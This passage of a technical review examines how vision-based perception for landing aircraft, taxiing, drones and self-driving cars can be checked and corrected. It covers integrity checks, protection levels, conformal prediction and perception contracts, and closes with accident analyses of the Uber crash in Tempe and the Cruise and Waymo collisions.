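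Beyer Bruvik and colleagues set the total risk at 1 in 100,000 and split it equally between noise and faults. They assumed that each corner is faulty in one image out of 10,000, so about one image in 2,500 contains a faulty corner. The check can therefore miss at most one such fault in 80. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, this gives λ ≈ 7.0 and k ≈ 4.6.

For the position along the runway, the worst fault is a sideways error at a near corner. Each pixel of this error moves the estimate by 2.7 m but adds only 0.044 to the trace, so g is about 61 m. Ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 3.8 m. The protection level is therefore about 61 × 7.0 + 4.6 × 3.8 = 445 m, of which noise contributes less than 20 m. The total agrees with the published value of over 400 m.

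At 2 km, the protection level along the runway exceeds 700 m, and the levels for sideways position and height range from 24 to 52 m. On a normal 3° approach, the aircraft is only about 105 m up at that distance. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues found two ways to reduce the protection levels.

- Another instrument can supply the aircraft's orientation, which leaves three unknowns instead of six. At 2 km, the protection levels fall to below 140 m along the runway, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m in height.
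- The network can mark more points along the runway's edges. At 1 km, the level along the runway falls from over 400 m with four points to about 32 m with 20 and below 26 m with 30.

The first calculation treats the supplied orientation as exact. With the simulated camera, a pitch error of 0.1° moves every corner by about 13 pixels, while the assumed noise is only 1 pixel. The second calculation assumes that errors at neighbouring points are independent, but a shadow along the runway's edge could shift many of these points together.

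All these results come from simulated measurements, not from images. They also rely on a linear approximation, in which the image changes in proportion to the position, that is inaccurate for errors of several hundred metres. The near end of the simulated runway would look 105 pixels narrower if the aircraft were 400 m farther away, but 245 pixels wider if it were 400 m closer.

The assumed fault rate matters more. With four corners, the method covers only one faulty corner at a time, because two correct corners supply four measurements for six unknowns. If faults are independent and each corner fails once in 10,000 images, two fail together in about 6 images out of 100 million, which is negligible. But if each corner fails more often than about once in 775 images, double faults alone exceed the total allowed risk of 1 in 100,000.

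It is also doubtful that errors at different corners are independent. A network that misidentifies the far end of the runway misplaces both far corners, as in the 184 m example. Valentin and colleagues call this a common failure mode. The protection level for four corners doesn't cover it, because monitoring two faulty points requires at least five points. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues leave measuring real fault rates to future work, whereas satellite navigation has historical fault records to draw on.

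### When the predicted uncertainties are wrong

Both the check and the protection level use the network's predicted standard deviations. If these are too small, the check produces more false alarms and, more dangerously, the protection level is too small. With k = 4.6, ordinary noise should exceed its share of the protection level once in 200,000 images. If the true standard deviations are 20 per cent larger than predicted, it does so about once in 7,000.

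If the predicted standard deviations are too large, the protection level is larger than necessary, but the check misses more faults because every residual counts for less. Doubling all the standard deviations divides S by four. Valentin and colleagues prefer slightly overestimated uncertainties, expecting this to keep the check sensitive to faults, but their formula implies that overestimation makes it less sensitive. The preference does make sense for the protection level.

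*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026) examined where such errors come from in YOLO-Pose models, which output an object's box and its keypoints in one pass. Its method left the trained model unchanged and added a small network that predicts the size and direction of each keypoint's likely error. These predictions tended to be overconfident because errors on training images are usually smaller than errors in operation.

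Large errors are also more common than a bell curve predicts. The usual training loss for these models has a fixed tolerance for each keypoint and does little to correct marks far outside it. A mark that is off by four times the tolerance has about 1/450 of the influence on training of one that is off by the tolerance itself.

Klushyn and colleagues compared two ways to calibrate the predictions on held-out images. Multiplying all the standard deviations for a keypoint by one factor corrected their overall size but still underestimated the number of large errors. A Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with thicker tails, fitted the errors best on COCO. Both methods gave better calibration than the uncertainty estimate built into YOLO26. Calibration was worse for small objects than for large ones, which matters for landing because the runway looks smallest at the start of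 the approach.

The shape of the distribution matters most for rare errors. Under a bell curve, an estimated corner falls more than five standard deviations from its true position about once in 270,000 images. Under a Student-t distribution with the same standard deviation and six degrees of freedom, this happens about once in 380. A protection level based on the bell curve would have to treat these errors as faults, which would then occur far more often than the assumed 1 in 10,000.

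Klushyn and colleagues also suggest removing keypoints with a large predicted uncertainty before calculating the position. This helps if many points remain. If there are only four corners, removing one leaves three, which give six measurements for six unknowns, so the solver can match them exactly and the integrity check no longer works.

Valentin and colleagues warn that even a calibrated network can be badly wrong in an unfamiliar scene while predicting a small standard deviation. Their check can still catch such an error if the marks don't fit the runway's shape, and the small standard deviation then makes S larger.

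### Sets of possible positions

Conformal prediction does not assume a bell curve. In *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, Yang and Pavone (2023) used it to draw a circle around each keypoint, then calculated every object position and orientation that fits the circles. Their network outputs a heatmap for each keypoint, showing the probability that it lies at each pixel.

1. On each calibration image, the software multiplies the distance between a keypoint's label and the heatmap's peak by the probability at the peak. A confident mistake therefore gets a high score.
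2. It keeps the highest score among the image's keypoints.
3. With 200 images and a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, it selects the 20th highest of these scores.
4. On a new image, the radius of each circle is the selected score divided by the probability at that keypoint's peak. If the score is 2, a peak probability of 0.4 gives a radius of 5 pixels, and one of 0.1 gives 20 pixels.

Because the score comes from the worst keypoint, every circle contains its own label simultaneously in at least 90 per cent of images on average. The set of possible poses is every position and orientation that places each known point inside its circle. If the circles contain the true keypoints, the set contains the true pose.

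For the simulated runway, suppose each circle has a radius of 5 pixels and is centred on the true corner. The near end could then be between 358 and 378 pixels wide, so the aircraft could be anywhere from about 970 to 1,030 m from it. If no position fits all the circles, at least one circle does not contain its true corner. A landing system could then reject the image. Yang and Pavone instead calculate a pose from points in the circles without requiring it to fit them all.

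The method was tested on 1,214 images of eight objects on a table. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the sets contained the true pose in about 90 per cent of images, usually within 5 percentage points. The 200 calibration images were also among the test images, so the test was not fully independent.

Estimates with high coverage were not always useful. For one object, an egg box, coverage was also around 90 per cent, but at most 0.2 per cent of the average poses had a mean reprojection error below 5 pixels. Some of the calculated limits on the rotation error were 180°, the largest possible error. Calculating a limit took about 8 seconds, during which an airliner landing at 70 m/s covers about 560 m.

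Yang and Pavone note that images from a single video usually aren't exchangeable, so engineers would have to take each calibration image from a different approach to a runway. To reach the risk of 1 in 100,000 used for the protection levels, they would need at least 99,999 approaches.

### From a tolerated position error to tolerated corner errors

Engineers can also start with the largest acceptable position error and calculate how accurate each keypoint has to be. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, did this for a parked aircraft with 23 keypoints, photographed from above. They calculated how much a small error in each keypoint changes the pose, and required that the effects add up to no more than the tolerance even if all of them act in the same direction:

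Σ |mᵢ|·dᵢ ≤ T.

Here dᵢ is the error allowed in one keypoint coordinate, mᵢ is the change in the pose per pixel of that error, and T is the tolerated pose error. Each of the pose's three coordinates and three angles has its own condition. Many combinations of dᵢ meet all six conditions, so Luo and colleagues search for one that makes the allowed errors large overall without letting the smallest become too small.

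Suppose an error of 20 m in the estimated position along the simulated runway is acceptable. A sideways error of one pixel changes this estimate by 2.7 m at a near corner, but only by 0.17 m at a far corner. The near corners could each be off by 3 pixels and the far ones by 10, because the combined error would be at most 2 × 3 × 2.7 + 2 × 10 × 0.17 = 19.6 m. Equal limits for all four corners would be about 3.5 pixels, which is needlessly strict for the far corners. This example covers only one coordinate, and a tolerance for height would add limits on vertical errors.

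With separate limits for each keypoint, existing verification software can test the network, even though it can't handle dependencies between keypoints. Luo and colleagues use it to check whether every keypoint stays within its limits for all mixtures of an original image and several altered versions. The alterations include added vehicles and people, and brightness changes of up to 2 levels on a scale of 255, but not changes in the camera's viewpoint, which occur throughout an approach.

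The limits are also approximate because Luo and colleagues assume that the pose changes in proportion to the keypoint errors. They therefore include a factor that shrinks the limits, and use random samples to estimate how often keypoints within the limits still produce an unacceptable pose. As with the minimum IoU in the enlargement theorem, engineers can test the limits beforehand, but the aircraft can't check them in flight.

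### Errors that fit another view

Residuals can't reveal an error when the wrong marks match the runway's shape perfectly. Suppose snow ploughs have cleared a strip that is 50 m wide but lies 5 m too far right. The network marks the corners of this strip, so in the simulated image the near marks are 37 pixels too far right and the far marks 9 pixels. The real runway would look exactly like this from an aircraft 5 m farther left, so the solver returns that position and every residual is zero. An error of 5 m may be harmless on a wide runway, but the residuals would also be zero if the strip were 20 m off.

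Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check weakens as the errors at different corners become more correlated, and can fail completely if the errors are perfectly correlated. Adding more points doesn't help in the snow example, because all the points along the strip's edges shift the same way. The protection level doesn't cover this error either, because it allows for only a limited number of faulty points.

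A geometry check can also miss a match to the wrong runway. Many airports have parallel runways of equal size. If the software uses the coordinates of the left runway but the network marks the corners of the right one, the estimated position is off by the distance between the runways, yet the marks still fit perfectly. A conformal set wouldn't reveal the error either, because its circles around the corners of the wrong runway would be as small as usual.

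Runways of different sizes can look the same in an image. A runway 2,000 m long and 30 m wide, seen from 1 km away, looks the same as one 3,000 m long and 45 m wide, seen from 1.5 km away and 1.5 times the height. Checking the four corners tests only the ratio of length to width, which is the same for both. If the software assumes the larger runway when the camera is viewing the smaller one, it overestimates the distance by 500 m and the height by 50%.

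Other measurements can reveal some of these errors. If the system assumes the wrong runway size, the estimated distance would shrink at 105 m/s while the aircraft approaches at 70 m/s. An independent speed measurement would reveal the mismatch. It wouldn't reveal that the system has confused the runway with a parallel one, because the position error stays constant. A satellite position could, but vision-based landing is partly meant for places where satellite signals are unavailable or unreliable. The network could also read the number and letter painted on the runway, though only once they are large enough in the image.

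### What happens after a rejection

With four corners, the check can detect a contradiction but can't identify the wrong corner, because the solver can match any three corners exactly. The software therefore has to discard the whole estimate. With more points, it could remove the suspect ones and repeat the check, but Beyer Bruvik and colleagues leave this to future work.

A position that passes the check may still be too uncertain to use. The system compares each protection level with an alert limit, the largest acceptable error at that stage of the flight. If the protection level is higher, the system marks its position as unavailable, and the aircraft relies on other instruments. For example, if the alert limit for sideways position were 10 m, the four-corner system with six unknowns would be unavailable at 2 km, where its protection level is at least 24 m.

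A single rejected image need not interrupt the landing, because the system can use motion sensors to update the last accepted position for a short time. At 30 images a second, a two-minute approach produces 3,600 images. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per image, about one approach in 28 would have a false alarm if the images were independent. Waiting for ten rejections in a row before interrupting the landing would avoid most of these interruptions. Ten images take a third of a second, during which an aircraft at 70 m/s travels 23 m. The system must not use the rejected positions during that time.

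If the rejections continue, the aircraft must either get its position from another source or break off the approach and climb. On a 3° approach at 70 m/s, it is about 40 seconds from touchdown at a height of 150 m, but only 8 seconds at 30 m. The backup also has to work in the conditions that caused the rejections. For example, a pilot may be unable to see the runway through the same low cloud that hides its corners from the camera.

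## Tests and accidents of whole systems

Like average coverage, an error rate per image doesn't limit how many errors occur in a row, and consecutive errors are much more dangerous for a moving vehicle than scattered ones. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second, and the software places an obstacle much too far away in 5 per cent of them. If these errors are scattered, each one makes a car at 15 m/s travel another 1.5 m before it brakes. If they come in a two-second run every 40 seconds, the car can travel 30 m before it reacts.

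The vehicle's reaction also changes the next image. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. They divided the taxiway into five bands. TaxiNet chose the correct band in 84 per cent of test images when the aircraft was on the centre line, but in only 37 per cent when it was one band to the left and 25 per cent when it was near the left edge, probably because most of the training images showed a centred aircraft. A small steering error can therefore move the aircraft to a position where the next estimate is less likely to be correct.

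Feedback can also help, since distances calculated from the ground contact point usually become more accurate as the car approaches. Tests on recordings leave out the vehicle's reaction.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits how wrong a vision system may be in each situation. For every true state of the vehicle, such as its position and heading, the contract lists the estimates that the network may output. The contract has to meet two conditions.

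- Conformance: the network's estimate is always on the list.
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever of the listed estimates it receives.

For example, when a car is 0.5 m left of the lane's centre, the contract might permit estimates between 0.2 and 0.8 m. Using a model of the car and its controller, engineers can prove that the car stays in its lane if the network's estimates meet the contract. This proof doesn't require analysing the network. They test separately, on labelled images, whether the estimates meet the contract.

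In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) built contracts for a drone that flies through gates and for an aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2,300 m from touchdown. Their software samples positions and lighting conditions, records the vision system's estimates, and fits a region of permitted estimates to them. This region is the contract. If it is too loose to prove a safe landing, the software narrows the range of conditions until it either completes the proof or finds a condition in which the landing fails. A low sun was one condition that could make the system unsafe.

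The number of samples comes from the formula

n = −ln δ / (2ε²),

where ε is the tolerated gap between measured and true conformance, and δ is the chance that the gap is larger. For a gap of 1 percentage point and a chance of 1 per cent, the software needs about 23,000 samples. If 99 per cent of them meet the contract, the true rate should be at least 98 per cent. But an approach from 2,300 m at 70 m/s lasts 33 seconds, or about 1,000 images at 30 a second, and 20 of these could still violate the contract. The proof of safety allows none.

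The formula also requires engineers to choose the contract before they draw the samples. The published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples that it uses to measure conformance, so the true conformance rate can be lower than the formula suggests. Measuring conformance on a second set of samples would solve this.

### Steering by the riskiest possible state

A vehicle can't apply its contract directly while driving, because the contract starts from the true state, which is unknown. The post-processor in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) inverts the contract to compute the set of true states that could have produced the network's estimate. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these were real. If the possible distances to the car ahead range from 18 to 30 m, the controller brakes as if the car were 18 m away.

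They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe.

1. If conformance holds, the set contains the true state.
2. The software considers only states from which the vehicle can still stay safe, and picks the riskiest.
3. The controller chooses an action that would keep a vehicle in that state safe.
4. The true state is no riskier, so the same action keeps the real vehicle safe.

The fourth step requires any action that is safe in one state to be safe in every less risky state. This is plausible for distance, since braking hard enough for an obstacle at 18 m is also enough for one at 30 m. The requirement fails for lane position. Suppose the car could be either 1.2 m left of the lane centre or 1.1 m right of it. The first state is riskier, so the controller steers right. If the car is on the right, steering right takes it out of the lane. Miao and colleagues measure lane risk by the distance to the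 edge, so their risk function doesn't meet this requirement.

A single measure of risk can also lead the controller to respond to the wrong danger. The risk function takes the largest of three weighted terms, for heading, lane position and distance. If the car could be either near the lane's edge and 20 m behind another vehicle, or well centred but only 12 m behind, the function can select the first state as the riskier one. The controller then brakes for a gap of 20 m, although the gap may be only 12 m.

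Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on a combined cruise control and lane-keeping system. YOLOv8n detected the car ahead, LaneNet found the lane, and a depth camera supplied distances. To learn the sets, they trained a Bayesian neural network on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of simulated driving. The network's weights are random, so repeated runs on the same estimate return different possible states.

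The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car stayed safe in all 54. With the two networks, it stayed safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies. In the other 45, with various levels of fog and rain, it left the lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe (73 per cent), and the nine clear-weather scenarios remained safe.

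The logs of the 12 remaining scenarios contained misses, where the learned set did not include the true state. On test data from new scenarios, the set included the true state in 91.2 per cent of cases. At ten images a second, that would mean almost one miss a second. A car can stay safe despite many such misses if the next image corrects them, so safety does not require the set to include the true state in every image. To show that misses caused the 12 failures, Miao and colleagues would also have to show that misses were rarer or milder in the 33 successes.

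How well the correction worked depended strongly on the controller. Each of the three controllers had 15 unsafe scenarios. The correction made all 15 safe with a simple geometric steering rule, 12 with a modified version of the Stanley controller, and 6 with a modified version of pure pursuit, which steers towards a point ahead on the path. All three used the same networks and learned sets. Engineers who replace the controller therefore have to test the correction again, even if perception stays the same.

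The 33 rescued drives took on average 2.8 per cent longer than drives with perfect perception, with increases ranging from 1.0 to 5.2 per cent. These figures don't compare the corrected system with the uncorrected one, which never completed these drives safely. In clear weather, where the networks were safe on their own, the corrected drives still took about 2.6 per cent longer than those with perfect perception. Completion time doesn't capture brief overreactions. In one clear-weather drive, the set of possible states widened as the road began to curve more, and the car steered much harder than it needed to.

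### Guards for a taxiing aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a guard that discards doubtful estimates and takes another image. They looked for rules, or combinations of values inside TaxiNet, that coincided with errors of more than 1 m in position or 5° in heading. One rule with eight conditions matched 755 of 5,554 images, and TaxiNet's error exceeded at least one of these limits on all 755. The guard needs no labels because it only reads values that the network already computes.

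On 11,108 further images, the guard rejected 1,983, or 17.9 per cent. The mean position error fell from 1.19 m to 1.07 m, and the mean heading error from 7.9° to 6.4°. To estimate the effect on the aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often TaxiNet confused one position with another. They calculated the probability that the aircraft would end up more than 8 m from the centre line, and the probability that it would turn more than 35° away from it. The guard reduced both probabilities.

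The guard's benefit depends on where the aircraft is. If the aircraft is near the right edge and pointing right, going straight on takes it off the taxiway at the next step. The probability that the controller does this, calculated from the published confusion rates, is 17 per cent without the guard and 11 per cent with it. Even in images that the guard accepts, TaxiNet mistakes an aircraft near the right edge for one on the centre line 23 per cent of the time.

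If the guard rejects ten images in a row, the system aborts. Păsăreanu and colleagues report an abort probability on the order of one in a million over four control steps. Their model treats each image as an independent draw with a 0.179 probability of rejection, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 1 in 30 million. But successive images are not independent. If low sun causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine too. In the extreme case where a first rejection always leads to nine more, 17.9 per cent of first images would lead to an abort.

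The aircraft in the model also stays still while the system takes new images, whereas one taxiing at 10 m/s would move 10 m while the system took ten images 0.1 seconds apart. The table of confusions stays the same throughout, so the calculated probabilities don't apply to airports or weather where TaxiNet makes different mistakes.

### Inflating obstacles

A planner can itself allow for perception errors by treating every obstacle as larger than it appears. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone planner that does this. It builds its obstacle boxes from lidar or depth-camera points, without a neural network, but a planner could enlarge a network's boxes in the same way.

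For each part of the drone's planned path, SANDO adds three margins to each side of a moving obstacle's box: a fixed allowance for estimation error, the distance the obstacle could travel by the end of that part, and half the drone's own size. In the flights with moving obstacles, the error allowance was 0.3 m and the assumed top speed of obstacles was 0.6 m/s. If the path has five parts of half a second each, the first two margins add up to 0.6 m for the first part and 1.8 m for the last. Using 1.8 m for the whole path would also be safe, but it would block space that the obstacle can't yet have reached.

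Kondo and colleagues prove that the drone avoids all tracked obstacles along the planned path if obstacles respect the speed limit, the drone follows its path exactly, and the box is good enough. For each direction, the last condition is

c + h ≤ ĥ + ε,

where c is the error in the position of the obstacle's centre, h its true half-length, ĥ the estimated half-length, and ε the error allowance. A box that is too large can therefore make up for a misplaced centre.

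A long object seen end-on violates this condition. Suppose a loaded trolley is 3 m long and 0.6 m wide, and only its narrow end is visible to the sensor. If the software sets the trolley's length equal to its width, the estimated half-length is 0.3 m instead of 1.5 m, and the estimated centre is 1.2 m too close. The left side of the condition is then 2.7 m and the right side 0.6 m, so the last 2.1 m of the trolley lie outside the box even after the error allowance. A drone that flies past the visible end and then turns in behind it could hit this uncovered part. Lengthening the box would cover the trolley only with a factor of 9, and the end-on view doesn't show that such a large factor is needed.

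In one flight, the tracker first recognised a moving obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the drone came closest to it. The sudden inflation then removed so much free space that 78 per cent of the planner's attempts to find a new path failed over the next 2.5 seconds, compared with 6.6 per cent during the rest of the flight. The drone passed safely, but with the smallest clearance in the hardware tests. Late detection was also the main cause of collisions in simulations where the drone relied on its own sensors. When simulations gave the planner the true positions of moving obstacles, the drone reached the goal without a collision every time.

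Too large a margin can leave the drone without a safe plan. If the planner blocks all the space an obstacle could reach, the blocked region may include the drone's position at the next update, and no path can start there. SANDO reduces this risk by first searching for a route that tends to keep away from moving obstacles, then applying the strict limits. If it still finds no path, the drone continues along its last plan and then hovers. That plan covers only a limited time, so an obstacle could later hit the hovering drone.

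Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, set the margin with conformal prediction. They record the largest estimation error during each run, so the method allows errors within a run to depend on one another. With 500 calibration runs and a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent, the margin is the 476th smallest of these errors. The controller avoids obstacles inflated by this margin, and under the method's assumptions the vehicle stays clear of the real ones in at least 95 per cent of runs.

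A guarantee per run suits driving better than a rate per image, but the runs in the test lasted only five seconds. An hour contains 720 such runs, so the guarantee would allow up to 36 failures an hour on average.

The calibration runs also have to use the same controller as the final system. A larger margin makes the vehicle take different paths, which can change the errors and therefore the margin. Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the margin stops changing. Their example is a simulated point that moves between round obstacles with noisy position measurements. The control commands cancel out of its estimation error, so the example doesn't show whether the margin would stop changing for a camera, whose errors depend on the view.

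As the margin grows, the region from which the controller can guarantee safety shrinks. Outside that region, there may be no command that meets the safety condition. The software can relax the condition to obtain a command, but it then can't guarantee safety.

### Training the network to err on the near side

Engineers can also change the network so that it makes fewer hazardous errors to begin with. Liao and colleagues measure such errors with a score called uncompromising spatial constraints (USC). It multiplies two numbers. One is the share of the label's area in the image that the predicted box covers. The other compares distances to the nearest point of the object and to the outermost corners that the car can see. It is 1 if the prediction places all three at the right distance or closer. If it places them at 25 m instead of 20 m, the second number is 20/25 = 0.8, and a box that covers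 90 per cent of the label scores 0.72. (The published formula for the second number takes a maximum where the explanation requires a minimum, and would give a box that is too far away full marks.)

Once a box meets all the conditions, USC can't distinguish it from a better one. For training, Liao and colleagues therefore use ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU), which gives more weight to the parts of the label near the camera car. The weight of a point is

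(distance to the label's centre / distance to the point)^α.

Suppose a car 4.5 m long is straight ahead, with its centre 10 m away, and α is 2. Its near end has a weight of 1.66 and its far end 0.67. A predicted box that is 1 m too close scores about 0.70, and one that is 1 m too far away scores 0.57. Both boxes have an ordinary IoU of 0.64.

Liao and colleagues added this measure to the training of SparseDrive, a system that learns perception and planning together. With α = 4, the collision rate fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, a drop of about 30 per cent. With α = 2, it fell to 0.086 per cent. The detector became slightly worse by ordinary measures, with its standard nuScenes score dropping from 52.4 to 51.5 and its tracking accuracy from 37.0 to 36.2.

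These rates are averages over ten training runs, but they come from nuScenes recordings rather than a closed-loop test. A planned path counts as a collision if it crosses a recorded road user.

The safety-oriented measure, EC-IoU, also revealed a weakness in roadside sensors. When Liao and colleagues combined a car's lidar with a lidar at an intersection, average precision from the car's viewpoint rose by 10.5 points. It rose by only 0.7 points when they matched boxes by EC-IoU, because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far from the car. With cameras and lidar together, the gains were 9.2 points under the original matching and 7.5 under EC-IoU. From the 7.5-point gain, they estimate that roadside sensors could cut collisions at a typical intersection from 5.5 to 2.7 a year. This estimate is mainly illustrative, because it assumes that collisions fall linearly as the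 score rises, at a rate partly inferred from other detectors.

Training adds no processing step that can fail on the road, but it sets no limit on the error of any particular box. Engineers can combine it with enlargement or clipping, but they would then have to measure the post-processor's margins again because the retrained network makes different errors.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's output in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h. The software then changed its classification of her several times.

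| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | None, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her movement. It therefore repeatedly treated her as stationary, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

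The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because false alarms could cause unnecessary hard braking. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment of detection, it would have hit her at roughly 30 km/h.

Both faults occurred in steps after detection. Enlarging her box would not have restored the lost history. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, half a metre of extra width would have brought the box into the car's path about a third of a second earlier, but the one-second delay would still have applied. The delay was meant to limit the effects of over-caution, and it removed most of the time left for braking.

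Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after a change of class and removed the delay. When Uber replayed the sensor data, the new version detected the woman 88 m away and began to brake about four seconds before the original time of impact. The replay shows that the changes would have helped in this case, but it doesn't show how often the new version would brake unnecessarily, which was the reason for the delay. The Safety Board named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety management, so the software faults alone don't explain the death.

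### Articulated and towed vehicles

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 16 km/h. Nobody was hurt. Cruise said the car first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus pulled out ahead. The software kept predicting the path of the front section and predicted that the rear would follow it, even though the car detected the rear slowing down. The car therefore braked too late. Cruise updated the software and, in April, filed a recall of 300 vehicles with the US road safety regulator.

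The car responded to a predicted position of the rear of the bus instead of the observed one, so a box that covered the visible rear would not have prevented this collision. An integrity check could have compared the two positions. If the prediction puts the rear of the bus 3 m ahead of where the sensors detect it, the car can brake for the nearer position. The check works only if the car detects the rear section.

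A similar failure followed in December 2023, when two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the cars' software mispredicted the pickup's movement. Waymo recalled the software of 444 vehicles in February 2024. As the second collision illustrates, errors in a fleet are not independent, because every car with the same software can make the same mistake when it meets the same object. A rare scene can therefore cause several accidents before anyone corrects the software.

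Each of these cases identifies a fault that a test should include, but none gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many articulated buses or towed trucks the same software had followed safely. Accident records also leave out the collisions that a post-processor prevented. To measure those, a company could rerun the planner on its logged drives without the post-processor and count how often the car would have braked later or passed closer. No company appears to have published such figures for vehicles in service.
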